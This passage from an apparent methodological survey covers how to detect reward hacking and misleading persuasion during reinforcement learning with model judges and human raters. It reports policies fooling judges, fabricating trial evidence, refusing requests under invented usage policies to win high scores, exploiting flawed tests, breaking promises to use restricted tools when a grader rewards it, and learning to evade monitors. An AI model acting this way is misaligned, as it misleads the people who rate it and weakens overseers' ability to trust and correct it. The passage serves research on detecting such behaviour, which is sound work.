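Wang could not determine whether the judge's own quality or its advantage over the policy is what matters. Two comparisons, chosen in advance, count against the advantage explanation. In one, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger advantage over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy. Yet the 3-billion-parameter judge had lost 30% of its ability by about step 17, while the 7-billion-parameter judge took until about step 45 to lose as much. But the twelve pairings share judges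 and policies, so even together they provided too little data to separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

Wang also searched for a measurement at step 0 that would predict the damage better than AUC. The measurement that did best on eight pairings did no better than AUC on three new judges. An evaluator can use a preliminary test to discard a bad judge, but can't rely on it to show that a judge that passes will stay good.

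Errors from Wang's policies also transferred less to a second judge than errors from Zhou's. Llama-3.2-3B rejected wrong answers that had passed the smallest Qwen judge about as well as it had at the start, or better. On errors that had passed the two larger Qwen judges, it lost 7% to 36% of its ability to reject them, though the upper end of that range includes some correct answers that the parser had misread. Each run therefore needs its own test of whether a second judge shares the training judge's weaknesses.

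### A stronger policy and a weaker judge

The policies in both studies were small, and Wang's policy learned little even from gold labels. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used a much stronger policy, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and let it reason at length on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems itself.

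The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and rose to 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. As it fell, the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth. Training with gold labels reached 77.3%. This looks more like typical overoptimization than Wang's results do, because accuracy at first rose with the judge's approval. If a policy still has something to learn, the judge's approval may roughly track its accuracy for a while, but the approval curve does not show when this stops.

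Kenton and colleagues then trained the same policy to criticize its own solutions, and showed the judge each criticism before its verdict. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%. The criticisms had to be limited to 150 words, because without a limit they grew long and the judge agreed with the critic on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right.

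### Fabricated evidence in a persuasion game

An evaluation can also count false statements, which is useful when the policy writes an argument that has no gold label. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, did this with criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. A policy with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor and received a list of the evidence. Over three turns it tried to convince a larger model, which played the judge of the case and reported a probability of guilt. The reward was the change in that probability.

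Over 100 training steps against a skeptical receiver, which started at a 10% probability of guilt, the smaller policy's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The number of fabricated claims per game rose from about one to more than six. Wei and colleagues never asked the prosecutor to fabricate claims, and they instructed it in the prompt to be honest about what it presented.

The receiver was unusually easy to deceive because it could not see the evidence list and had been told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A person with the same instructions might also have believed the invented evidence, but a rater who knows that models make mistakes would have more reason to doubt it.

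The fabrications also became more blatant. When Wei and colleagues showed a model the evidence list and asked whether a fabricated claim was true, it made fewer mistakes on claims from late in training than on claims from the start. The policy had learned to fabricate more often, but it is unclear whether it had learned to fabricate more convincingly. A false positive rate measured with a receiver that can't check anything would not distinguish between the two.

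### What a judge's approval can stand for

None of these experiments had people judge the same answers throughout training, so they do not show whether human approval would have risen too. A model judge can mislead an evaluator by accepting errors that people would reject, which causes a false alarm about persuasion, or by rejecting errors that people would accept, which hides the problem.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a case of the first kind in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Policies trained against small judges that reasoned before scoring earned very high marks from the gold judge by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The same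 strategy worked on a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as the judge, where one such policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of creative-writing prompts. A person who asked for a story would be unlikely to approve of such a refusal. Using a large, independent judge did not prevent the problem here, but reading a dozen answers would have revealed it.

*AlpacaFarm* shows that a model judge can match human raters on single comparisons and still give a curve of a different shape over training. A single GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 65% of comparisons, and a further human rater agreed on 66%. With human feedback, the policies first improved and then got worse as optimization continued, but with GPT-4 in place of people the decline disappeared. It returned when the researchers used 13 differently prompted judges and flipped a quarter of the training verdicts at random.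 The researchers think that inconsistent verdicts produce a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit. Because the judges supplied both the training data and the final ratings, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using them only for measurement.

A hurried human rater may not finish reading a long solution, while a model judge processes all of it. The difficulty that Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had with long solutions might therefore not appear in a judge's curve.

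The wording of the judge's prompt can affect measured approval more than the policy does. Zhou had Llama-3.1-8B judge the same 1,920 programs under a strict and a lenient instruction. Among the programs selected using the judge's verdicts, approval was 11 points below the true pass rate with the strict wording and 72 points above it with the lenient one. The height of a judge's approval curve is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison to human ratings.

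### Why one calibration at the start is not enough

Researchers usually justify a model judge by comparing it with people on one set of answers. Liu and colleagues found that such a test can predict little about how policies trained with the judge will perform. After fine-tuning, their reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed much less in their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set. But the policies trained with them performed very differently, because training produced answers unlike those in the test set.

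Agreement between a model judge and human raters can rise during training. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a model judge supplied the reward for short answers to factual questions, and people checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The training judge's agreement with them rose from 89% to 95%, and none of the six judges tested accepted an answer that people had rejected. The judges were given the reference answers, so sounding convincing could do little to raise the policy's reward. Only 36 of the later answers were wrong, so the false positive rate could still be as high as about 8%.

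People need to check the model's verdicts at the checkpoints on which the conclusion depends. Wei and colleagues used a model to count the fabrications and had people review its verdicts on 30 games, with 95% agreement. The games came from the untrained policies and from policies trained with a penalty for manipulative tactics, but none came from the unpenalized policies at step 100, which had produced the sixfold rise. The reviewers also started from the model's verdicts, which may have drawn them toward agreement. An increase this large is unlikely to be mostly counting error, but the check does not establish how accurate the count was for the policies that fabricated most.

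*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes a better procedure. Its three authors rated 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge's rankings agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with one another, but it rated some kinds of response as less harmful than they did. They therefore trusted its scores for relative changes during training but not for absolute levels. Even the relative changes need a further check, because a single agreement figure for all training steps can't show whether the judge became more lenient as training went on.

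### Calibrating at every checkpoint

In a study of human approval, the evaluator can use the judge to rate every answer and ask people to rate a small random sample from each checkpoint. These people should work under the study's time limit and instructions, without knowing the judge's ratings. The judge should not have contributed to the reward, and its version, prompt and settings must stay fixed. If the provider withdraws the judge model halfway through, the evaluator has to rescore all the saved answers with its replacement.

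Measuring agreement between the judge and the raters requires separate samples of right and wrong answers, because overall agreement can hide an important drop in agreement on wrong answers. Suppose the judge and the raters agree on 90% of right answers throughout, while their agreement on wrong answers falls from 70% to 50%. If correctness rises from 50% to 80% over the same period, overall agreement rises from 80% to 82%.

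An invented example shows what happens to wrong answers when the calibration is done only once. At each of two checkpoints, people rate 100 wrong answers that the judge has also rated:

| | Step 0 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge | 30 | 60 |
| Accepted by people | 34 | 41 |
| Accepted only by the judge | 8 | 27 |
| Accepted only by people | 12 | 8 |

At step 0, the human false positive rate is 4 points higher than the judge's. An evaluator who applied that correction to the whole run would estimate a human rate of 64% at step 100, but the rate in the sample is 41%. The policy may have become somewhat more convincing to people, but most of the rise in the judge's curve comes from errors that only the judge accepts.

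The correction at each checkpoint is the share of answers that only people accept minus the share that only the judge accepts. Adding it to the judge's false positive rate on all the wrong answers gives an estimate for people. If b and c are the numbers accepted only by the judge and only by people, n is the sample size and d = (c − b)/n is the correction, its standard error is

√(((b + c)/n − d²)/n).

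This gives standard errors of 4.5 points at step 0 and 5.6 at step 100. The correction changed by 23 points, about three times the standard error of that change, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. With 25 answers per checkpoint, the standard errors would be twice as large and the same change could easily be noise. A sample that small can be enough to detect a judge that has failed completely, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but not to estimate a correction precisely.

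When several people rate the same answer, the evaluator should also keep their individual verdicts. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that combining the ratings of people who disagree often makes model judges appear to match or surpass human raters. A majority vote would also hide a split among raters over a persuasive wrong answer, which is useful information. It is better to report the judge's agreement with the raters separately for answers that divided them and answers that did not.

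The judge's curve is a reasonable guide between two human-rated checkpoints if the correction is about the same at both. If the correction changes between steps 80 and 120, the evaluator should have people rate more answers from the steps in between and rely on those ratings. Even when the judge's ratings have drifted from people's, they can help the evaluator choose which checkpoints to examine, because a sudden rise in the judge's approval marks a change in the answers, even if people don't rate the new answers any higher.

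## Setting a warning threshold and testing it

Developers set a warning threshold to decide in advance which measurements will make them stop and investigate. After a run, it is easy to find a threshold that would have given good warning, so there is little reason to trust a threshold until it has been tested on runs that were not used to choose it.

### Dating, detecting and predicting an onset

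The onset is the first training step at which the measurements meet a stated criterion for divergence. *Dating* an onset means finding that step after the run, with all the data available. *Detecting* it means raising an alarm during the run, using only the checkpoints tested so far. *Predicting* it means estimating beforehand whether or when it will occur. A method can do one of these well and be useless for the others. For example, a curve smoothed with results from later steps may date an onset precisely, but it can't be used to identify the onset at that step because the later results don't exist yet.

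*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives the most explicit rule for dating the start of reward hacking. Its training environment, CHERRL, has a known flaw in the reward. One model judge scores each answer against written criteria, and a second adds a flawed bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as a certain phrase or self-praise. The software records the two parts separately, so the researchers know how much of the reward comes from the flaw.

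The rule requires the average reward to exceed the clean score by 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, and the chosen feature to appear in 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the highest-scoring answers. Each of the 12 pairs of thresholds gives a date. The researchers take the most frequent date as the onset and report the earliest and latest as a range. The two conditions overlap more than they seem to, because the bonus is 0.5 and a gap of 0.10 therefore means that a fifth of all answers earned it. The second condition adds a check by requiring a text search, as well as the judge, to find the feature.

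Six of the eight combinations of task and feature diverged, with onsets from step 68 to step 478. In the most sudden case, all 12 pairs put the onset between steps 91 and 95. In the most gradual case, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443. The choice of threshold therefore matters much more when the change is gradual than when it is sudden, which is a good reason to report the range of onsets.

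Wang measures how much of its initial ability to reject wrong answers a judge has lost, and calls this the *fooled fraction*:

(FPR − starting FPR) / (1 − starting FPR).

The onset is the first step at which the fooled fraction reaches 0.3 in two successive five-step windows, or 0.5 for the stricter version. Because the formula accounts for each judge's starting point, a judge that initially accepts 40% of wrong answers reaches 0.3 when it accepts 58%, while one that starts at 22% reaches it at 45%.

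A threshold should lie well below the level at which past curves flattened. With Wang's strongest judge and smaller policy, the fooled fraction leveled off at about 0.37. Only one of the four runs passed the stricter threshold of 0.5, at step 119, so chance fluctuations probably decided whether a run had an onset at all. At 0.5, the larger policy seemed to fool this judge in about half the time the smaller one needed, but at 0.3 there was no clear difference.

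The milder onset usually came before accuracy on the training samples peaked, so Wang warns that it does not mark the point where the reward stops helping. A developer who stopped training there would have missed part of the rise in accuracy, although much of that rise was probably sharpening.

### The published rules on the invented run

Three other studies use simpler criteria. *SimHack* dates the onset to the first step at which half of all sampled programs exploit a loophole. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tracks the share of outputs that are wrong, accepted by the judge and of one known type. This share must exceed its starting value by 0.05 at two successive evaluations. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with flawed tests. They count a program as an exploit if it passes at least 80% of the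 flawed tests but less than 10% of the full ones, and they require a quarter of all programs to be exploits at two successive evaluations.

The table applies these rules to the invented run with five checkpoints, numbered 0 to 4. It replaces the share of exploits with the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, which is the nearest equivalent when people judge the answers.

| Rule | Measure at checkpoints 0 to 4 | Criterion | Onset | Known at |
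|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, milder | Fooled fraction: 0, 0, 0.17, 0.42, 0.67 | 0.3, twice running | 3 | 4 |
| Wang, stricter | Same | 0.5, twice running | Unconfirmed | – |
| *Which Loopholes Get Found?* | Wrong and accepted: 0.24, 0.20, 0.23, 0.29, 0.40 | 0.05 above start, twice running | 3 | 4 |
| Beigi and colleagues | Same | 0.25, twice running | 3 | 4 |
| *SimHack* | Same | 0.5, once | None | – |
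| CHERRL, gap only | Approval gap: 0.16, 0.10, 0.13, 0.21, 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.12, once | 0 | 0 |

A useful warning rule for human approval has to measure change from the start of training. CHERRL's gap condition is met before training begins, because human raters already accept some wrong answers, whereas the gap in CHERRL itself starts near zero. Subtracting the starting gap moves the onset to checkpoint 4. The fixed threshold of 0.25 works here only by chance, since the run starts at 0.24 and a little noise could push it over. *SimHack*'s criterion cannot be met while most answers are right, because the share of answers that are wrong and accepted can't exceed the share that are wrong.

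Except for the rule that fires at once, none of these rules dates the onset before checkpoint 3, but the false positive rate had already risen from 0.40 to 0.50 at checkpoint 2. A rule requiring a 10-point rise in this rate at two successive checkpoints would date the onset at checkpoint 2 and raise the alarm at checkpoint 3, before correctness fell. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of threshold.

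### Signals from the log and from the model itself

Other signals might give earlier warning than the raters' verdicts. The CHERRL researchers built a language-model agent that searches a training log for the onset of exploitation, using tools for sampling and counting. It has access to the prompts, answers, criteria and total reward, but not to how the reward divides into clean score and bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses which feature the policy is exploiting, then narrows down when that feature became common.

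The best version missed the reference dates in the six diverging runs by 4, 5, 6, 7, 16 and 82 steps, and the 82-step miss still fell within the range for the most gradual run. Simpler monitors, which read a few answers at each of 16 steps without comparing the steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Comparing answers over time seems essential, because a single answer with a friendly closing phrase looks harmless. In a trial with a weaker model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and dated an onset at step 631 instead of 116.

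However, the agent had the complete log, so the test measured how well it could date a divergence afterwards, not whether it could detect one during training. The researchers scored it only on runs that had diverged. Running it on the two runs that never diverged would have given at least a first indication of false alarms.

Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on problems whose tests had three known weaknesses. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that exploited these weaknesses and asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other models graded the replies. The probe score is the share of programs for which the checkpoint answered all three questions well.

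Averaged over runs, the probe score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and sustained exploitation began at about step 164. The score also helped predict later exploitation beyond what the current exploitation rate could. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of programs were exploits, the exploitation rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high. But the researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, and the 40-step lead between the averaged curves does not show how often the alarm would be wrong in a single run.

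They also looked for the same knowledge in the model's internal activations. For each question, they computed the difference between the average activations for high-scoring and low-scoring replies, then measured how strongly each checkpoint's activations pointed in that direction. This signal appeared a few steps before the corresponding replies did. The signal for recognizing how an exploit works appeared last, at about step 96. But the researchers computed the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, after exploitation had become common, so nobody could have used them at step 96 of the same run. Directions from a finished run would give early warning only if they also worked in the next run.

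A similar test for human approval would involve asking a checkpoint whether an answer is right, whether a hurried reader would accept it, and why. Nobody appears to have tried this. A policy might also become persuasive without being able to explain how, since training can reward a style the model never describes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a behavior and a developer or group of users who want the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The difference between the two copies'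 behavior shows how much the model follows the grader's preferences over those of the developer or users.

In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that an early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On harmless choices of programming style, the model also tended to side with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other parties changed much less.

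Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for this tendency during training, not only after deployment. However, they report a trend in only one run and do not set a threshold or make a forecast. A model that takes its grader into account might also learn to persuade human raters, but the study did not measure whether people found the model's wrong answers convincing.

### Forecasts made before training

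The exposure measure in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* forecasts which weakness of a judge a policy will exploit first. Exposure is the rate at which the policy produces a pattern, times the rate at which the judge accepts it, times the number of answers per training step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about six rewarded answers per step.

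The experiments used 14 known patterns, including a lone opening brace and a bare claim that the answer is correct. These patterns made up 19 of 174,760 responses from the untouched policy, which was too few to study, so the researchers added them to the fine-tuning data at controlled rates. The policy came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure.

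The researchers then recorded predictions for ten more runs before training began. They correctly named the first exploited pattern in nine, and in all nine it emerged within the predicted range of steps. On three judges not used to develop the method, an exposure cutoff correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs. However, the method does not predict which pattern will later replace the first one, and on easy problems even patterns with high exposure stayed rare.

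An evaluator could apply the same calculation to human approval. Exposure, computed with the training reward, shows which kinds of error training is likely to make common, and a small test with raters shows which of these errors people accept. An error with high exposure that raters often accept is worth tracking on its own curve across checkpoints. The calculation covers only errors that someone has listed, and subtle mistakes in an argument are harder to list than a lone brace.

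*SimHack* forecasts when exploitation will become dominant. For each programming problem, its simulator tracks the probabilities that the policy will solve the problem, exploit the loophole or do neither. It learns from finished runs how each training step changes these probabilities, then simulates a new recipe many times. The main test uses only some of the 325 runs in the full collection. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and forecast eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, having run each recipe ten times.

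The simulator's forecasts missed the median onset by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe missed it by 23.5%, which partly reflects how much onsets vary between runs. One recipe had zero error for both methods, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and the researchers assigned them the last step as their onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

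The researchers also used the simulator to choose four orders for presenting the training problems. In real training, exploitation took nearly twice as long to become dominant with these orders as with four ordinary ones. The forecasts depend on the problem pool and the loophole staying the same, so they can't predict a weakness that was absent from the earlier runs.

Of these signals, only exposure and *SimHack*'s forecasts did well on runs not used to develop them. Wang's blind test of another pre-training measure was inconclusive. No published warning signal appears to have been tested with human raters.

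### A rule for human ratings

An evaluator who wants an alarm based on people's verdicts can start with the false positive rate on matched questions. The alarm rule should name this one measure in advance. If approval, the gap and the false positive rate for each type of error can all trigger the alarm, false alarms will be more frequent than the rate calculated for any one of them.

The baseline should have more ratings than any later checkpoint, because every comparison uses it. If the measured starting rate is 3 points too low by chance, every later checkpoint will seem 3 points worse, and waiting for a second signal will not correct the error. Mixing the starting model's answers into every session can provide the extra ratings.

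The smallest rise that matters has to be judged by its consequences rather than by statistics. If 45% of answers are wrong, a 10-point rise in the false positive rate means raters accept 4.5 more wrong answers per 100 answers. That may be tolerable in a writing assistant but not in a tool that checks drug doses. The alarm threshold should be lower than the smallest rise that matters, because if both are 10 points, a true 10-point rise will trigger the alarm only about half the time.

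The threshold must also account for repeated testing. Suppose the evaluator has ratings of 400 wrong answers at the start and at each of eight later checkpoints, so that a difference from the start has a standard error of about 3.5 points. With no real change, a single comparison will show a rise of 7 points or more about 2.3% of the time. Over eight checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 18%. The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of comparisons. Keeping the risk below 5% for the whole run allows 0.6% per comparison, which requires a threshold of 8.7 points.

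Requiring two successive signals also reduces false alarms. Two false signals in a row occur about 0.4% of the time, which gives a risk of at most 3% over the seven possible pairs. The rate would be about 0.05% if the comparisons were independent, but they share a baseline. The table compares the three rules when the true rate rises by 10 points and stays there.

| Alarm criterion | Risk of false alarm over the run | Rise caught at its first checkpoint | Rise caught by the second |
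|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points, once | At most 18% | 80% | 92% |
| 8.7 points, once | At most 5% | 64% | 80% |
| 7 points, twice running | At most 3% | Not possible | 69% |

The higher threshold handles pure sampling noise better than requiring two signals does, because it catches more real rises and can catch them one checkpoint earlier. Requiring two signals helps with the many faults that affect only one measurement, such as a careless group of raters or an answer format that the parser cannot read. No threshold based on sampling error protects against these. A reasonable compromise is to investigate after one signal and change the training only after two.

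### Measuring false alarms and lead time on past runs

These calculations assume that only the sample of answers varies. Real runs fluctuate for other reasons too, so the evaluator should test the rule on finished runs, one checkpoint at a time, without using data from later checkpoints. To judge whether an alarm was false, the evaluator also needs a separate definition of the event the alarm is meant to precede, such as a lasting fall in correctness or a false positive rate that an untimed review confirms is 20 points above its starting value.

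Any run without the event can be used to measure false alarms, including control runs rewarded with gold labels. If the rule never fires in ten such runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is still 26%. It would take 59 runs without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 5%. Tuning the threshold on these runs makes the false-alarm rate look lower than it is, so some should be set aside for the final test.

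When a run ends before an onset, *SimHack* records the last step as the onset, which makes onsets look earlier than they are. Wang instead uses a statistical model that treats the onset as occurring at some unknown later step. For the four runs with the strongest judge and the smaller policy, using the last step gives a typical onset of about 161 steps, while Wang's model gives 192.

A team should count lead time from when it has the result, not from the onset date the rule later assigns. Suppose a human signal has the same 40-step lead as the probe of Beigi and colleagues, which crosses its threshold at step 124, before an event at step 164. If the team tests every 20 steps and needs two signals, it will collect the answers at steps 140 and 160. If rating takes as long as 15 training steps, the alarm comes at step 175, after the event. To get the alarm in time, the team would have to test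 more often, act on the first signal or pause training while people rate the answers.

Almost no past runs have human ratings, so a team has to begin with model judges. It can apply the rule to a judge's verdicts on saved answers from dozens of old runs, then ask people to rate answers from just before and after some of the alarms. This shows how the rule behaves on the judge's curve and gives a rougher idea of whether human ratings also change around its alarms. During a new run, the judge can serve as a sensitive first stage, since a false alarm there only leads to an extra session with raters.

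### What to do when the alarm sounds

The quickest checks are for measurement errors, such as a parser that no longer recognizes right answers. The team should also check how many answers hit the length limit, whether the prompts or the raters' instructions have changed, and whether raters have become more lenient toward the starting model's answers too.

If these checks find nothing, experts without a time limit should read a sample of the wrong answers that raters accepted, mixed with similar answers from the starting model, without being told which model wrote each one. They can confirm that the answers are wrong, describe the error, and judge whether a careful person could have found it in the time the raters had. Once reviewers suspect a particular feature, the CHERRL researchers recommend the procedure their agent followed in its successful cases. Reviewers count how often the feature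 appears at widely spaced checkpoints, find where it begins to rise, and look more closely there. The finding is convincing if the feature was rare before a particular stretch of training, increased during it, and stayed common afterwards.

If the alarm proves correct, the team should go back to a checkpoint from before the estimated onset, which may be earlier than the alarm. In the invented run, a 10-point rule triggers the alarm at checkpoint 3 but places the onset at checkpoint 2, so checkpoint 1 is the cautious choice. Checkpoint 2 answers five more questions in every hundred correctly than checkpoint 1, but raters also accept more of its wrong answers. Whichever checkpoint the team chooses then needs a test on fresh questions.

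Continuing from an affected checkpoint with a better reward may stop the policy from using exploits without removing its ability to recognize them. Beigi and colleagues switched a run to the full tests at about step 180, when 40% of its programs were exploits. The share fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the probe score hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests 80 steps after the switch, exploitation returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

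Closing only the weakness that the review has found is also risky. When Beigi and colleagues repaired two of the three weaknesses, the policy moved to the third, and 60 steps later about half or more of its programs exploited it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, blocking the pattern that had become dominant delayed the first exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another. Before restarting, a team should look for other errors that the same reward would accept.

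### Keeping the alarm out of the reward

If training subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the alarm's raters or model judge mark an answer as misleading, the policy can avoid the penalty either by making fewer convincing errors or by making errors that the alarm misses. Training rewards both, so the alarm may stop triggering even though people are still being misled.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalized answers that a monitor flagged as exploits. When the monitor was a model judge, the policy still learned to exploit the tests in most runs on programming tasks. The share of exploits with blocks of explanation after the code rose from 5% without monitoring to 29% with it, and these blocks made the judge slightly more likely to miss an exploit. Simulated monitors that made random errors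 worked as well or better at similar or lower accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the policy to learn. Human errors are not random, because people tend to overlook the same things, which is why an alarm for persuasion is needed.

Developers can have a similar effect when they choose among recipes, even if the reward includes no penalty. A team that tries thirty recipes and keeps the one that sets off the alarm least has optimized against the alarm, though far less strongly than a training run would. Using the alarm once, to stop a run and repair its reward, reveals little that later training could exploit. The team can use what the reviewers learned about the errors to design a better reward, as long as the alarm's questions, gold labels and individual verdicts stay out of the training data. After several rounds of repair, the team needs new questions and new raters, because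 the old alarm has influenced every recipe it kept.

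## What the evaluation costs

The cost of rating depends mainly on how small a change the evaluator wants to detect. Detecting a 25-point rise in the false positive rate requires about 60 wrong answers per checkpoint, but detecting a 10-point rise requires more than six times as many.

### How many wrong answers a change requires

To compare two checkpoints, the evaluator needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

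wrong answers from each, where p and q are the false positive rates at the two checkpoints. The number z₁ limits false alarms and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number z₂ sets the *power*, the probability of detecting a real change, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%. The first factor is then 7.85.

For a rise from 0.40 to 0.65, n is 7.85 × 0.4675/0.0625, or about 59. For a rise from 0.40 to 0.50, n is about 385. Halving the change roughly quadruples n, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.45 needs about 1,530.

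In each setup, Wen and colleagues had about 100 questions that both policies answered incorrectly, enough to detect a rise of about 19 points from 40%. The 24-point rises on the story questions were well above that threshold. The 18-point rise in programming started from a lower rate, and by this formula detecting it required 108 wrong answers. A 10-point rise would have had only about a 30% chance of reaching significance.

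Wrong answers also become rarer as the policy improves. If 90% of its answers are right, the evaluator needs about 3,850 questions to collect 385 wrong answers. Sampling several answers to each question reduces the number of questions needed, but wrong answers to the same question tend to resemble one another.

Small changes in correctness are just as hard to detect, but a larger sample takes no rater time when a program checks the answers. With 200 problems, Wang could not rule out gains in greedy accuracy at step 50 of 6 points for one policy and 9 points for the other. Detecting a 5-point gain from an accuracy of 0.55 takes about 1,530 problems per checkpoint, or fewer if both checkpoints answer the same problems.

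### Repeated raters and repeated comparisons

The formula assumes independent judgments, but judgments by the same rater are correlated. A lenient rater accepts more answers than average, so a second judgment from that rater adds less information than one from someone new. If each rater judges m of the wrong answers at a checkpoint, and any two of a rater's judgments have correlation ρ, the required number of judgments is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

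Suppose 35 raters share the 385 wrong answers, 11 each, and ρ is 0.05. The factor is then 1.5, so the evaluator needs 578 judgments if new raters make the extra ones. If the same 35 people make them, each judges more answers, which raises m and brings the total to about 813. Five raters could never make enough, because their judgments are equivalent to at most 5/0.05 = 100 independent ones, however many answers they judge.

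When every rater judges answers from all checkpoints, each rater's general leniency cancels out when the checkpoints are compared. Raters then differ only in how strongly the later answers mislead them. Wen and colleagues accounted for this in their significance tests by computing one change in error rate per rater, so their sample size was the number of raters. This is why their p-value was as high as 0.049 even though their ten programmers judged 500 programs.

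Extra verdicts on the same answer add little information. The programmers' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another. If that figure also held among wrong programs alone, three verdicts on one program would provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. It is usually better to spend the money on evaluating new answers.

Making several comparisons also raises the number of wrong answers needed per checkpoint. Ten checkpoints allow nine comparisons with the starting model, and dividing the 5% risk among them raises z₁ to 2.77 and the number needed from 385 to about 640. An evaluator who names a single comparison in advance, such as the first checkpoint against the last, needs only 385.

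### From judgments to hours and pay

Before any of these corrections, a study of ten checkpoints with 385 wrong and 385 right answers each would require 7,700 judgments, or 385 hours of rating at three minutes per judgment. On the story questions, Wen and colleagues paid raters $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. At those rates, total pay would be between $11,550 and $23,100, and $18,480 if 60% of judgments were correct.

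Half of this money pays for rating right answers, which shows whether raters have merely become more lenient. Rating only 100 right answers per checkpoint would reduce the total to 4,850 judgments. But four in five answers would then be wrong, and raters who noticed might become more suspicious.

At ten minutes each, 7,700 programming judgments take about 1,283 hours. Wen and colleagues paid $1 to $9 per program, depending on the verdict and the rater's confidence, so the judgments would cost between $7,700 and $69,300. At an average of $5 each, or $30 an hour, they would cost $38,500. Kirchner and colleagues allowed 45 seconds for a grade-school mathematics solution, and at that rate the same number of judgments would take about 96 hours.

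Recruitment adds to these figures. If no rater works for more than four hours, the limit Kirchner and colleagues set, the study needs 97 people for the stories or 321 for the programs. Wen and colleagues also used practice judgments to select their raters, which took up to 56 hours in total.

New gold labels can take longer to produce than the ratings. If three readers each spend 15 minutes on 500 story questions, the labels take 375 hours, but the resulting reference answers can be reused at every checkpoint. If experts have to review each answer separately, they must repeat the work at every checkpoint. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took about 50 minutes per answer to review code. At that rate, reviewing 7,700 answers would take more than 6,400 hours, which is a strong reason to use tasks that a program can check.

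The published studies used less rater time than the ten-checkpoint story study would. Wen and colleagues report 150 hours of human work, probably about half of it on programming, since 500 programs at about nine minutes each take 76 hours. The 15,983 judgments in Kirchner and colleagues' main campaign took at most 200 hours.

### Computing time

Checking for false approval takes little computing beyond the training itself, but repeated runs and control runs can take a lot. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the story experiment with full stories, each run used about eight A100 GPUs for three days, or about 576 GPU-hours. They could do only one run at a time and often waited days for the hardware. This is partly why they did not test the new model and the new prompts separately.

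The 325 runs in *SimHack* took about 9,000 A100 hours. Runs with the 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 49 hours each, while the ten runs of the smaller model used to fit the simulator took about 133 hours in total. Simulating recipes therefore takes less compute than training the larger model on each one when a team compares three or more.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, a run like the rerun costs about $1,150. Three runs with different seeds and a control run cost about $4,600, well below the raters' pay for the ten-checkpoint story study. For a large commercial model, computing can easily cost more than the raters. Twenty raters need about two hours to judge 770 story answers, and leaving 10,000 processors idle for that long costs $40,000 at the same price, more than the raters' pay for all ten checkpoints. In that case, a developer has good reason to let the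 run continue during the rating and discard the later steps if necessary.

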